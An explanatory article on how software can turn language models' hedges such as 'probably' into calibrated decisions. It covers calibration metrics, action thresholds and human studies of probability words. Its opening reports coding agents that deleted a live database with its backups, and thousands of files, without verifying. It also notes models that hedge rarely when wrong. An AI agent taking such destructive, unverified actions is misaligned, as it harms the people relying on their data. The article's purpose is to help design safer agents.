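# Turning language models' hedging words into calibrated actions

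## What must be true before software can act on a word like "probably"?

Large language models are programs that generate text, and they power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their answers often contain hedges, which are words or phrases that express doubt, such as "probably", "I think" and "it appears that". Some papers call these "epistemic markers". Developers also build the models into agents, which are software that carries out tasks by running commands, editing files or sending messages, often with nobody reviewing each step. A person who reads "probably" can stop and think about it, but an agent needs a rule for whether to go ahead, check, ask someone or stop after each hedge.

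Suppose an agent is freeing disk space on a company's server. It finds a folder that nothing seems to have opened for a year and, just before the delete command, outputs "These files are probably unused." Should the command run?

The case is made up, but agents do delete things they shouldn't. In *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’*, Ticong (2026) relayed a founder's account of an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 inside the coding tool Cursor. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file, then deleted the live database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, along with the backups. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) puts the outage at 30 hours. Five months later, in *'I broke something'*, Fadilpašić (2026) described a coding agent that deleted 48,000 files in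 just over 100 seconds. Nobody can step in within nine seconds, so any weighing of doubt has to happen in software before the command runs.

### From uncertainty to a word, a number and an action

For "probably" to be useful to that software, the word has to match the model's internal uncertainty, a program has to turn the word into a probability, and the probability has to lead to the right choice between deleting and leaving alone. Each of these steps can fail while the others work.

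Language models do seem to have an internal confidence signal that affects their behaviour and that a word like "probably" could express. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with an option not to answer. Artificially strengthening the internal activity that goes with high confidence made one model, Gemma 3 27B, decline fewer questions, and weakening it made the model decline more. But the models' stated confidence and the probabilities they assigned to their answers each carried only part of this signal.

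Models lose more information about their confidence when they put it into words. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, estimated the average internal confidence behind each hedge in 13 models. Different hedges had similar averages, and the average for a given hedge varied by type of task. Models also learn to write from human text, and *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) points out that people can hedge to be polite or to avoid blame, not because they are in doubt. Sometimes a model doesn't hedge at all. The same paper cites a March 2025 test in which ChatGPT answered questions about news articles wrongly 67% of the time and hedged in 7.5% of its responses. That model is now old, but a missing hedge is the worst failure for a rule that acts on hedges, because there is no word to trigger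 it.

To turn the word into a number, someone must decide whose meaning to use, because people use "possible" for anything from 17% to 89%, according to studies that Ulmer and colleagues review. The software's action must then depend on that number. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Wang, Zhou and colleagues told models that the penalty for a wrong answer was up to 100 times the reward for a right one, but the models still answered almost everything. The software also needs a number for how bad a mistake would be. *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (2026), a paper on voice agents, notes that designers typically know this only in words like "hard to undo".

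### Signals that a program can read

The hedge has three rivals as a source of the probability.

Stated confidence is the percentage or labelled class a model gives for its own answer when asked. Kumaran and colleagues used ten classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

Token probability is the probability a language model assigns to each candidate for the next token, or small piece of text, as it generates an answer. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. This product tends to shrink as answers get longer, so researchers often take its T-th root for an answer of T tokens. Both figures apply to one exact wording, so if the model could word the same conclusion in five ways, each wording may get a low probability even though the conclusion never varies.

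Sampling consistency avoids the wording problem by asking the model the same question again, for example 20 more times, and measuring the share of new answers that do not contradict the original. If five of the 20 contradict it, the score is 0.75. Liu and Cohan use the method as an offline diagnostic because it requires so many extra runs.

Hedges are easier to obtain than other signals of a model's confidence, and they are often the only signal available. Other programs in a chain of agents see only the text that a model produced, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) observe in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, so they cannot use its token probabilities.

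### Calibration, the Brier score and discrimination

A confidence signal is calibrated if its values match how often the answers are right. For example, about 70% of the answers given 70% confidence should be right. This is a weaker property than it sounds. Suppose the agent examines five folders and concludes that all of them are unused. It is right about A, B and C and wrong about D and E. The table shows three invented sets of confidence values for those five answers.

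| Folder | "Unused" is | Flat | Inflated | Sharp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| B | right | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| C | right | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| D | wrong | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| E | wrong | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| *Calibration error* | | 0 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| *Brier score* | | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| *AUROC* | | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Calibration error, which papers usually report as expected calibration error (ECE), is computed by grouping answers with similar confidence. Each group's gap is the difference between its average confidence and its share of right answers. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size, so a perfect score is zero. For the inflated values, three answers have a gap of 0.05 and two have a gap of 0.85, which gives an ECE of 0.37.

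The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better. The flat values give three squared differences of 0.16 and two of 0.36, which average 0.24.

Discrimination is how well the signal separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how high or low its values are overall. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Assigning confidence at random gives an expected AUROC of 0.5.

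The flat signal is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which two folders to spare, because it always reports the agent's average accuracy. The inflated signal separates the folders perfectly, but a reader who took 0.85 at face value would delete two folders that are in use. Calibration error ranks the flat signal above the sharp signal, even though any sensible user would prefer the sharp one. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that a model can push calibration error toward zero just by predicting the dataset's overall accuracy. The Brier score resists this because, on average, only the true probabilities minimise it. AUROC doesn't detect inflation at all, since adding the same amount to every confidence leaves the order unchanged.

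Inflation is easier to fix than the flat signal. Given enough past cases, a program can learn that 0.85 from this agent means "wrong" and relabel it. Relabelling can't fix the flat signal, because its scores don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, collected published measurements of discrimination on factual questions and found that AUROC values cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. They then simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 and an error rate of 25%. To cut the error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model also had to withhold 52% of its right answers. The loss was still about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85 and dropped below 5% only from about 0.95. For the cleaning agent, such losses would mean leaving a lot of junk on the disk.

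### The action threshold

How sure is sure enough? Let deleting an unused folder earn 1 point, let deleting a folder that someone needs lose L points, and let holding back score 0. If p is the probability that deleting is right, then deleting is worth on average

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L.

Deleting is at least as good as holding back when this is 0 or more. Collecting the terms in p gives p(1 + L) ≥ L, so the agent should act when

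p ≥ L / (1 + L).

The right-hand side is the action threshold. The last column below applies it to an agent whose "probably" means exactly 80%.

| Loss L | Act when p is at least | Average points from acting at p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | +0.6 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.91 | −1.2 |
| 100 | 0.99 | −19.2 |

If a wrong action loses as much as a right one gains, software can act on any reading of "probably" above 50%, but if it loses 100 times as much, no ordinary reading of the word is high enough. At some losses in between, the word's vagueness matters because the software should act if "probably" means 92% but not if it means 75%.

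*Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (Song, Ward and colleagues, 2026) credits the rule to Chow, who published it in 1970. Doctors have worked with a similar treatment threshold since a 1975 article by Pauker and Kassirer, according to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, a paper on rural Burkina Faso. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) applies the rule in reverse, starting from a desired confidence t and setting the penalty for a wrong answer at t/(1 − t), so that answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above t. The penalty is 9 for a target of 0.9 and 3 for a target of 0.75 (the paper mistakenly gives 2).

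The formula relies on several assumptions. One is that holding back scores 0. If it scores v instead, the threshold becomes (L + v)/(1 + L). When a disk is full and a server is about to crash, holding back does harm, so v is negative and the threshold falls. The formula also assumes that the agent can only act or hold back. Often it can also look more closely or ask somebody, and a rule with more than two options has more than one threshold.

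Then p has to be the probability that the whole action is right, not just that one sentence is true. *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* gives the example of a voice agent that has to get right whether somebody was addressing it, who was speaking and what they said. With 0.95 confidence in each, the combined probability is only about 0.86. The same applies to the cleaning agent if it must have the right folder, the right access records and no colleague who still needs the files. At L = 10, each part exceeds the threshold of 0.91, but the deletion as a whole doesn't.

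Finally, the probabilities must be calibrated, as Song and colleagues stress. In the five-folder example at L = 4, the inflated signal is above the threshold of 0.80 for every folder, so the agent deletes all five and ends with 3 − 8 = −5 points. The sharp signal earns 3, and the flat one leads the agent to delete nothing. At L = 10, the inflated signal does best by luck. Its 0.95 passes and its 0.85 fails, so the agent deletes exactly the right three folders, while the sharp signal's 0.90 falls just below the threshold and earns nothing. The decision depends on the signal's numerical values near the threshold, and a good ranking doesn't guarantee that those values are accurate.

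### Calibrated words, faithful words and calibrated action

"The agent's hedges are reliable" can mean different things, and people who study them are not always measuring the same one.

A hedging word is calibrated when the claims it qualifies are true as often as the software assumes. If the software treats "probably" as 75%, then about 75 of every 100 folders labeled "probably unused" should be unused.

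A model's words are faithful when they match its internal uncertainty, whether or not its claims are true. *MetaFaith* (2025) rates how decisively each claim is worded from 0 to 1, estimates the model's internal confidence in the claim on the same scale, and subtracts the average gap between the two from 1. A claim with a decisiveness of 0.9 and an internal confidence of 0.5 scores 0.6.

An agent's actions are calibrated when they succeed at least as often as the stakes require, which means at a rate of L/(1 + L) or higher.

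An agent's words can be faithful to its internal confidence but badly calibrated. For example, an agent might read the access records of the wrong server, reach the same conclusion on every rerun, and report with high internal confidence that files are "almost certainly unused" when they are in daily use. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and think that only more knowledge can remove them. Calibrated words can also be unfaithful. If an agent attaches the same hedge to every folder, that hedge may match its overall success rate even though its internal confidence varies widely between folders.

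Neither property guarantees the right action. If a program receives an 80% that has both properties and still deletes with a loss of 10 at stake, its decision rule is at fault.

A system can also act well even if the model's hedging words are poorly calibrated. In what Kalai and colleagues call "behavioral calibration", the model gets a confidence target and should answer only when its confidence is above it. An auditor then compares accuracy and error rates across several targets without asking the model for a probability. Song and colleagues ignored the agent's own confidence statements. Their agents answered questions about hospital records by querying a database, and separate classifiers used the record of each run, including the queries, error messages and empty results, to estimate the chance that the answer was right. The system then applied Chow's threshold. With GPT-4o as the agent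 and a loss of 1, the accuracy of the delivered answers rose from 54% to 69%, while the share of questions answered fell from 84% to 55%.

At a loss of 9, the same system withheld almost everything. It scored +0.03 points per question, the same as refusing every question, while the agent without the monitor scored −3.02. Refusing was the right choice, but it also exposes a loophole in the definition, because an agent can avoid all wrong actions by never acting. A success rate therefore means little without the number of cases it is based on.

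An agent can also have a high average success rate while taking some bad bets. If nine deletions are certain to be right and a tenth has a 30% chance, the average is 93%, above the 0.80 that a loss of 4 requires. Yet the tenth deletion has an expected value of −2.5 points. An auditor would have to find the weakest hedge on which the agent still acts and count how often those cases turn out well.

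## What do people take probability words to mean, and how do they decide on them?

A program that converts "probably" into a number could use the number people give for it. Researchers have asked people for such numbers since at least the 1960s, and the answers seem at first to be good enough for a lookup table.

In *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, Mosteller and Youtz (1990) gathered the average meanings of 52 expressions from 20 studies. The respondents were mainly students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers. The averages for most expressions varied only modestly between studies, even though the studies asked their questions in different ways and settings. "Certain" averaged 95%, "always" 98%, and "never" and "impossible" 1%. The meanings had been stable for 20 years, and translation into other languages changed them only mildly.

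Mosteller and Youtz found that adding "very" to a probability word roughly halves its distance from the end of the scale. If "likely" means 70%, it is 30 points short of 100%, so "very likely" should be 15 points short, or 85%.

The exception was "possible", which meant distinctly different things to different people. If one reader takes it to mean "can't be ruled out" and another takes it to mean "about even", the average of the two matches neither interpretation.

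### Why steady averages can hide disagreement

Average readings of a probability word are steady across studies partly because averaging cancels out individual differences. If individual readings of "likely" follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points, the average of 100 readers has a standard error of 15/√100, or 1.5 points. The averages from two studies of 100 people each will then usually land within about 4 points of each other, even though two readers picked at random will differ by 17 points on average.

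In *How Medical Professionals Evaluate Expressions of Probability* (1986), physicians, medical students and other professionals put percentages on 12 expressions. The three groups had almost the same medians, but individuals gave different numbers for words like "likely". In *Lost in the Middle*, Ponce (2026) charted the answers of 5,174 respondents and found that they agreed at the extremes but disagreed widely about "possible".

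The average probability that people assign to a word is the right figure for someone addressing many people, such as a health agency that wants to know how the public as a whole will interpret a warning, but it is much less useful to someone who has to act on one message from one sender.

### From a word to a curve

Asking each reader for one number also misses that a phrase can fit several probabilities to different degrees. Most people think "likely" fits 70% well, 60% fairly well and 20% not at all. A membership function records how well a phrase fits each probability, for one reader in one context, with a score from 0 (no fit) to 1 (perfect fit).

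Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986), in *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms*, found a way to measure these curves without asking anybody for a number. They used pictures of spinners, which are wheels of chance with coloured sectors, so that the size of a sector displays a probability. Rapoport, Wallsten and Cox (1987), in *Direct and Indirect Scaling of Membership Functions of Probability Phrases*, then used the method with 20 graduate students. For "likely", it worked like this:

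1. A screen shows the word with two spinners below it. One might be 59% yellow and the other 77% yellow.
2. The student moves an arrow towards the spinner whose chance of landing on yellow the word describes better. The stronger the preference, the further the arrow goes.
3. The student does this for every pair. Six probabilities, from 0.50 to 0.95, make 15 pairs.
4. For each probability, the researchers average how strongly the student preferred it to the others.
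5. They rescale the averages so that none is below 0 and the best-fitting probability scores 1.

The students also rated the spinners one at a time, which is quicker. Nearly all the curves kept their shape, but the scores were often higher for every spinner, which makes a phrase look vaguer. So some of the measured vagueness comes from the rating method.

Most of the curves either had a single peak or sloped steadily towards one end of the scale. Phrases with "very" nearly always gave slopes (36 of 40 curves). Of the 40 curves for "possible", 22 had one peak, six rose, three fell and nine had no shape that made much sense. Each student's curves changed little between sessions, which were generally a day or two apart (the average correlation was 0.86). But the curves differed so much between students that Rapoport and colleagues called averaging them "meaningless".

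Some evidence suggests that the curves capture meaning and aren't just a product of the task. Wallsten and colleagues used them to predict separate judgments of which of two phrases better described a single spinner. Later experiments used them to predict how quickly people compared phrases and which lotteries they chose.

To decide anything, though, a reader has to get from the curve to a number. Wallsten and Budescu (1995), in *A review of human linguistic probability processing*, give a weighted mean for this:

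W = ∫ p μ(p) dp / ∫ μ(p) dp,

where μ(p) is the score of probability p and both integrals run from 0 to 1. With only a handful of measured points, you multiply each probability by its score, add up the results and divide by the sum of the scores. The obvious alternative is to take the peak of the curve.

The curve shows how well each probability fits the word, so it isn't a probability distribution, even though the formula looks like the mean of one. A score of 0.5 at 60% means that 60% is a middling fit for the word, not that there is an even chance the speaker had 60% in mind.

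### Two readers of "likely"

Suppose the cleaning agent now needs approval before it deletes anything, and it reports that a folder is "likely unused". Two administrators, Ana and Ben, read the message. Their scores for "likely" are made up for this example.

| Probability | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.80 |

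Ana's figure is (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3) / 2.5 = 1.6 / 2.5 = 0.64.

Suppose a correct deletion gains 1 point and a wrong one loses 3. Deleting is then worthwhile only if the probability that it is correct is above 0.75. By Ana's reading, deleting is worth 0.64 − 0.36 × 3 = −0.44 points, so she refuses. By Ben's reading it is worth about +0.2, so he approves, though both applied the rule correctly and neither misunderstands English.

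A lookup table that used their average, 0.72, would give Ana's answer here. If the loss were 2 instead of 3, the threshold would be 0.67 and the same table would give Ben's answer. Using the peak instead of the mean can also change the answer. Ben's peak is at 0.9, so at a loss of 6, where the threshold is 0.86, deleting is the right choice by his peak but not by his mean.

Who is right depends on how often the folders this agent calls "likely unused" really are unused, which a survey of readers can't measure. If 70% of them are, each of Ben's approvals loses 0.2 points on average.

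### Differences between people, and within one person

Individuals seem to use only a few probability expressions, but the expressions vary widely from person to person. In a 1988 experiment by Budescu, Weinberg and Wallsten, described in Wallsten and Budescu's review, 20 people described 11 spinner probabilities in their own words and used 111 different phrases. Renooij and Witteman (1999), in *Talking probabilities*, asked 53 people, mostly Dutch students, to list the probability expressions they considered common. The average list had only about eight entries, but together the lists contained 144 different expressions, 95 of which came from only one person each.

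Wallsten and colleagues also asked their subjects for the lowest and highest probability that each term could stand for. The median width of one person's range was about 0.1 for "almost certain" and "almost impossible", and over 0.5 for "possible". Someone whose "possible" runs from 0.2 to 0.7 could use it for a probability of 0.2 and later for one of 0.7, and be consistent. Professional training doesn't eliminate this variation. *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers* (Dhami and Mandel, 2022) reports that "possible" spans 63 percentage points for some physicians.

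A personal dictionary that records what each writer means by each word would have helped with Ana and Ben, but only partly, because the same person can use a word inconsistently. In the 1988 experiment, people described the same spinners on several occasions, and in about half of the cases the variation within one person was larger than the variation between people.

### How context changes the number

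The same reader also gives the same word different numbers in different situations. People take "probable" to mean a higher probability when it describes snow in the North Carolina mountains in December than in October. They seem to mix the word with what they already expected. Even weather forecasters, whose service has official meanings for such words, do this when the subject isn't the weather.

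The effect of severity is less certain. Wallsten and Budescu cite a 1990 study of medical scenarios in which people took phrases to mean higher probabilities when the consequences were worse. But serious illnesses are usually rarer than mild ones, which makes the effect of severity hard to separate from that of the base rate. A 1991 study also found that cancer patients responded similarly whether the side effect was illness or death.

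Teigen (2022) notes in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* that doctors may, out of tact, say a tumour is "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is. Patients often recognise such understatements. A patient who takes a frightening "possibly" to mean 70% may just be correcting for the doctor's tact, but that figure would be too high if the doctor meant the word literally.

Wallsten and Budescu report that political forecasters and students disagreed more about the meaning of most probability expressions in a specific context than when the words stood alone, probably because they also interpreted the context differently.

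In two experiments, people who received a verbal forecast generally placed it closer to 0.5 than the sender had intended. A sender might mean 95% by "almost certain", for example, and the reader might take it as 88%. For risky actions, this makes the reader more cautious at both ends of the scale. The reader is less sure than the sender that an "almost certainly unused" folder is unused, and more worried than the sender that a folder "very unlikely to be in use" is in use. With a threshold of 0.9, the reader would leave the folder alone even though the sender's 95% justified deleting it.

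A probability phrase can affect a decision independently of the number it stands for. "A small probability" draws attention to the chance that something will happen, while "unlikely" draws attention to the chance that it won't. Dhami and Mandel describe a study in which people were readier to recommend a treatment when a positive phrase described its chance of working than when a negative one did, even though the positive phrase's membership curve peaked at a lower probability. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that probability words convey an implied recommendation more clearly than they convey a probability, and that numbers do the reverse. This is a problem for any scheme that converts words into numbers, because some human decisions that look like responses to a probability are actually responses to an implied recommendation.

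### Avalanche forecasters and "likely"

Scotland's avalanche forecasters use the word "likely" in their warnings. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, Ebert, Miller and colleagues (2025) asked 19 of the 24 active forecasters and 112 people who use the forecasts how many of 100 slopes would avalanche if triggering was "possible", "likely" or "very likely".

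| Phrase | Forecasters' average | Forecasters' range | Users' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 23 | 2 to 50 | 28 |
| Likely | 48 | 8 to 64 | 50 |
| Very likely | 72 | 28 to 90 | 72 |

The two groups' averages are nearly the same, as in the medical studies, but individual answers vary widely. Ten of the 19 forecasters put "likely" at 50% or less, although people outside avalanche work usually put it between 60% and 80%.

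Ebert and colleagues suggest that the base rate and severity of avalanches lower the probability that forecasters mean by "likely". The official description of the "high" danger level says that triggering an avalanche is "likely", but an earlier estimate put the actual chance at that level at no more than 10%. Because an avalanche is so serious, a forecaster may be reluctant to call even a 10% chance of one "unlikely".

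The form of the question also affected the answers. Other users, who answered with a percentage chance or a degree of certainty, gave higher numbers. Across all three forms, the users' average for "likely" was 59.

The spacing between the words was more consistent than their numerical values. Starting from 59.4 for "likely", Mosteller and Youtz's rule for "very" predicts 79.7 for "very likely", and the users' actual average was 79.4. For the forecasters, the rule predicts 74, and the actual average was 72. This suggests that a program can trust the order of two hedges more than the number attached to either, at least for phrases as closely related as these.

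### Do people make worse decisions with words?

Several teams used bets to test whether people decide worse when they get their odds in words, and the effect was surprisingly small.

In the 1988 experiment, subjects bid for lotteries or rated their attractiveness. They saw the chances as numbers, as spinners or as phrases they had supplied earlier. With numbers they won 1.2% more and lost 4.7% less, and their bids and ratings were almost identical in all three forms. This was an easy test for words, since nobody had to interpret another person's vocabulary.

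Budescu and Wallsten made the task harder in 1990 by splitting it between two people. A forecaster saw the spinner and described the chance in words or numbers, and a decision maker who couldn't see the spinner bid for the gamble. Average bids and expected gains were still the same whether the forecaster used words or numbers.

Erev and Cohen (1990), in *Verbal versus numerical probabilities*, used basketball games instead of spinners. Sports writers and sportscasters forecast events such as one player outscoring another, once in words and once in numbers. Students then ranked gambles on these events, knowing only the forecasts and the payoffs. They did well above chance, and equally well with verbal and numerical forecasts. A more controlled study by González-Vallejo, Erev and Wallsten (1994) also found no overall difference between the two.

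But the 1994 study showed that the equal totals came from different behaviour. In each set of gambles, the bigger prizes had the smaller chances. People's rankings followed the prizes when the odds were verbal and the probabilities when the odds were numerical. The prize was the better guide to a gamble's value in half of the sets and the probability was in the other half, so both ways of ranking earned about the same. If the probability had been the better guide throughout, people would have done worse with verbal odds. Wallsten and Budescu's explanation is that people give more weight to whichever information is more precise.

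Words can also have advantages. People in gambling experiments are known to choose one bet over another and then offer more money for the one they rejected. In *Effects of probability mode on preference reversal*, González-Vallejo and Wallsten (1992) had 60 people choose between lotteries and bid for them, using six analysts' probability estimates in words and in numbers. Preference reversals were significantly rarer with words.

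People did worse with words than with numbers in more complicated tasks. In one experiment, people used a forecaster's message to estimate how many times in 100 an event would occur. Verbal messages worked as well as numerical ones when there were two possible outcomes, but not when there were four. In *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers*, Mandel, Dhami and colleagues (2021) found that people averaged and multiplied probabilities less accurately and less coherently with words than with exact numbers. Dhami and Mandel add that people given words more often guess instead of calculating. Multiplying matters for actions like the folder deletion, which is right only if several things are true at once.

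So for a single simple bet, people lose little on average by hearing the odds in words rather than numbers. That shouldn't much reassure someone building an agent. Wallsten and Budescu note that decisions varied somewhat more with words, even where the averages matched. In a lottery experiment, one reader's overestimate and another's underestimate can largely cancel out. But when a wrong deletion does 100 times as much harm as a correct one does good, a single overestimate can undo the benefit of 100 correct deletions.

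### Why people send words but want numbers

Erev and Cohen also noticed that people's preference for words or numbers depends on whether they are speaking or listening. Their basketball experts preferred to give opinions in words, while most of the decision makers preferred to receive numbers. Nearly half of the decision makers (47%) preferred to use words when speaking and get numbers when listening. In a later survey of 442 students, 65% preferred to express uncertainty in words and 70% preferred to receive it in numbers. Hardly anyone preferred to send numbers and receive words.

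The reasons people gave are sensible. They said that words are easier and more natural, and that numbers are more precise. A speaker with a vague opinion may also feel that saying "70%" implies more knowledge than they have. Presumably, listeners know that people use probability words differently and would rather have even an unreliable number than guess what the speaker means by a word.

Speakers can also choose vague probability words to protect themselves. Dhami and Mandel review experiments on forecasters who gave low odds to something that then happened. Those who had said there was "a small chance" lost less credibility than those who had called it "doubtful". "A small chance" draws attention to the possibility that the event will happen, which protects the forecaster if it does.

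Whether people prefer words or numbers depends on the situation. Physicians prefer words less strongly when they describe a drug's more severe side effects, and people are more willing to put numbers on things like random variation than on their own lack of knowledge. Teigen reports that listeners want numbers less when the probabilities are poorly known. He also describes a "congruence principle", originally from Budescu and Wallsten, under which an estimate should be only as precise as the uncertainty allows. By that standard, "probably" can be more honest than a number, but the listener may still have to act on it.

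### Imprecise opinions, precise actions

Wallsten and Budescu write that "one can have imprecise opinions but cannot take imprecise actions." They think people keep the whole vague meaning of a probability word in mind for as long as they can and narrow it, possibly to a single value, when a task forces them to.

In their model of the narrowing, the reader ignores every probability whose membership score is below some cut-off, then picks one of the rest at random, with chances proportional to their scores. With a cut-off of 0.5, Ben is left with 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, which have scores of 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0. His chance of picking 0.7 is 0.5/2.3, or 22%. With the approval threshold at 0.75, he therefore refuses about one "likely unused" folder in five and approves the rest, even though the word and the stakes never change. Ana, with a cut-off of 0.3, picks 0.8 and approves 12% of the time.

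This would explain how words can produce decisions that are similar on average to those based on numbers, but more scattered. Over many decisions, the values a reader chooses average out to the weighted mean of those above the cut-off, and people also treat numbers from others as somewhat vague. An earlier experiment on lottery choices supports the model, but Wallsten and Budescu acknowledge that they accept the general assumption about narrowing without evidence for all of it.

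Ben still has to pick one option, even if some are intermediate, such as archiving the folder for a month or asking the team that created it. More options also mean more probability thresholds that can fall within the range "likely" covers.

Software that uses a lookup table gives a probability word the same number every time, which removes the variation in how people interpret it. But Erev, Wallsten and Neal argued in 1991 that vague language can benefit a group because its members act on it differently, so at least some of them are likely to succeed. If a thousand copies of an agent share one table and its number for "likely" is too high, all thousand will delete folders they should have left alone.

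## Did official word lists make intelligence reports clearer?

Ana and Ben disagreed because nobody had told them what "likely" meant. An organisation can try to fix that by publishing a list that gives each phrase a range of probabilities. American intelligence officials began working on such lists in the 1950s, after one of their reports misled its readers.

### What did "serious possibility" mean?

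In March 1951, US intelligence agencies concluded in a joint estimate that a Soviet-bloc invasion of Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility." Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that had approved the wording, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him a few days later what odds it stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds.

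Kent then put the question to the rest of the board. They had all agreed on the sentence, but the odds they gave ranged from 20–80 to 80–20. In a later survey, which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer made well known, 23 NATO officers put percentages on sentences that differed only in the probability phrase. They broadly agreed about "better than even" but differed widely on most of the other phrases.

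To prevent this, Kent and a colleague chose 11 phrases and attached odds to each. They soon decided that neither the evidence nor the words could support such fine distinctions, so they started again from the numbers and kept only five levels. These were "almost certain" (93%, give or take about 6 points), "probable" (75%, give or take 12), "chances about even" (50%, give or take 10), "probably not" (30%, give or take 10) and "almost certainly not" (7%, give or take 5). The list had no phrase for 15%. It also listed "unlikely" as a synonym for "probably not", at about 30%, but a note to readers on the same page put it at about 25%.

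Two of his other rules also apply to language models' hedges. He wanted writers to keep "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and never to put an adjective in front of it. Readers would then know to make contingency plans, but wouldn't mistake the word for a probability. He also addressed doubled hedges such as "we believe it is likely". Each half meant about 75% on his list, and multiplying them gives 56%, which is hardly ever what the writer intends. He ruled that "likely" sets the odds and "we believe" doesn't change them. A program that reads "I think these files are probably unused" needs a similar rule.

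Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", thought that his definitions gave language a bogus precision. He admitted they had one good argument, that many readers would miss the distinctions however carefully a writer drew them. He gave up on an agreed list, and other offices kept their own vocabularies. Photo interpreters used "possible" for roughly what he called "probable", and "probable" for his "almost certain".

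### The 1976 trial of percentages

The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) later tried using numbers. Marchio (2014), in *If the Weatherman Can*, traces the idea to two generals who ran the agency in the mid-1970s and thought if weather forecasters could give percentages, intelligence analysts could too. In January 1976, analysts began adding percentages to the judgments in selected reports. They also added a letter from A to C to show their confidence in the source material.

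At the end of the trial the agency asked 750 readers for their opinion, and 128 (17%) replied. Most of them liked the percentages and few liked the letters. So few replies are weak evidence of what the typical reader thought, but the agency went ahead. From July it put percentages on all major judgments in one of its main report series and dropped the letters. The practice lasted until at least August 1977 and probably, in some form, for another two years.

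Marchio found no definitive explanation in the archives for why it stopped. The officials who had pushed hardest for it left their posts in 1977, and many other readers had never wanted it. A study that year, based on interviews with 97 producers and users of intelligence, found them apparently satisfied with "probably" and "likely", even though the words meant different things to different readers. Some analysts worried that a percentage would make a hunch look like a measurement. One analyst who wrote these reports also blamed poor training and a failure to track how often the judgments turned out right. The lack of tracking seems the most damaging, because without it nobody can tell whether an analyst's "70%" is any more informative than "probably".

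Interest in official word lists returned after the agencies wrongly judged in 2002 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. National estimates began to include a box that ranked phrases from "remote" to "almost certainly", still without assigning them numbers.

### Three scales in use

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, gave their analysts official numerical ranges for probability words in *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. The Federation of American Scientists' list of published directives, *Intelligence Community Directives*, shows no successor, and the later amendments deal with training and an ombuds office, not the probability bands.

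The table shows it alongside the UK government's scale, from *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), and the scale that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) adopted in 2010, as Teigen reports it. The US directive offers two sets of terms and strongly encourages analysts not to mix them.

| US Directive 203 | UK yardstick | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance / remote: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0 to about 5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |
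| Very unlikely / highly improbable: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: about 10–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Unlikely / improbable: 20–45% | Unlikely: about 25–35% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance / roughly even odds: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: about 40% to under 50% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
| Likely / probable: 55–80% | Likely or probable: about 55–75% | Likely: 66–100% |
| Very likely / highly probable: 80–95% | Highly likely: about 80–90% | Very likely: 90–100% |
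| Almost certain / nearly certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: about 95% to under 100% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |

A 40% chance is "unlikely" on the US intelligence scale, a "realistic possibility" on the British scale and "about as likely as not" on the IPCC scale. The British scale has no phrase for exactly 50%. The IPCC's ranges are nested, so a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely".

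The numbers also change over time. Britain's Defence Intelligence developed the first version of the yardstick in the early 2000s, according to the UK government. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) reproduces a Defence Intelligence list that put "unlikely" at 15–20%. The current range is 25–35%. A program that looks up "unlikely" in a British report therefore needs the report's date.

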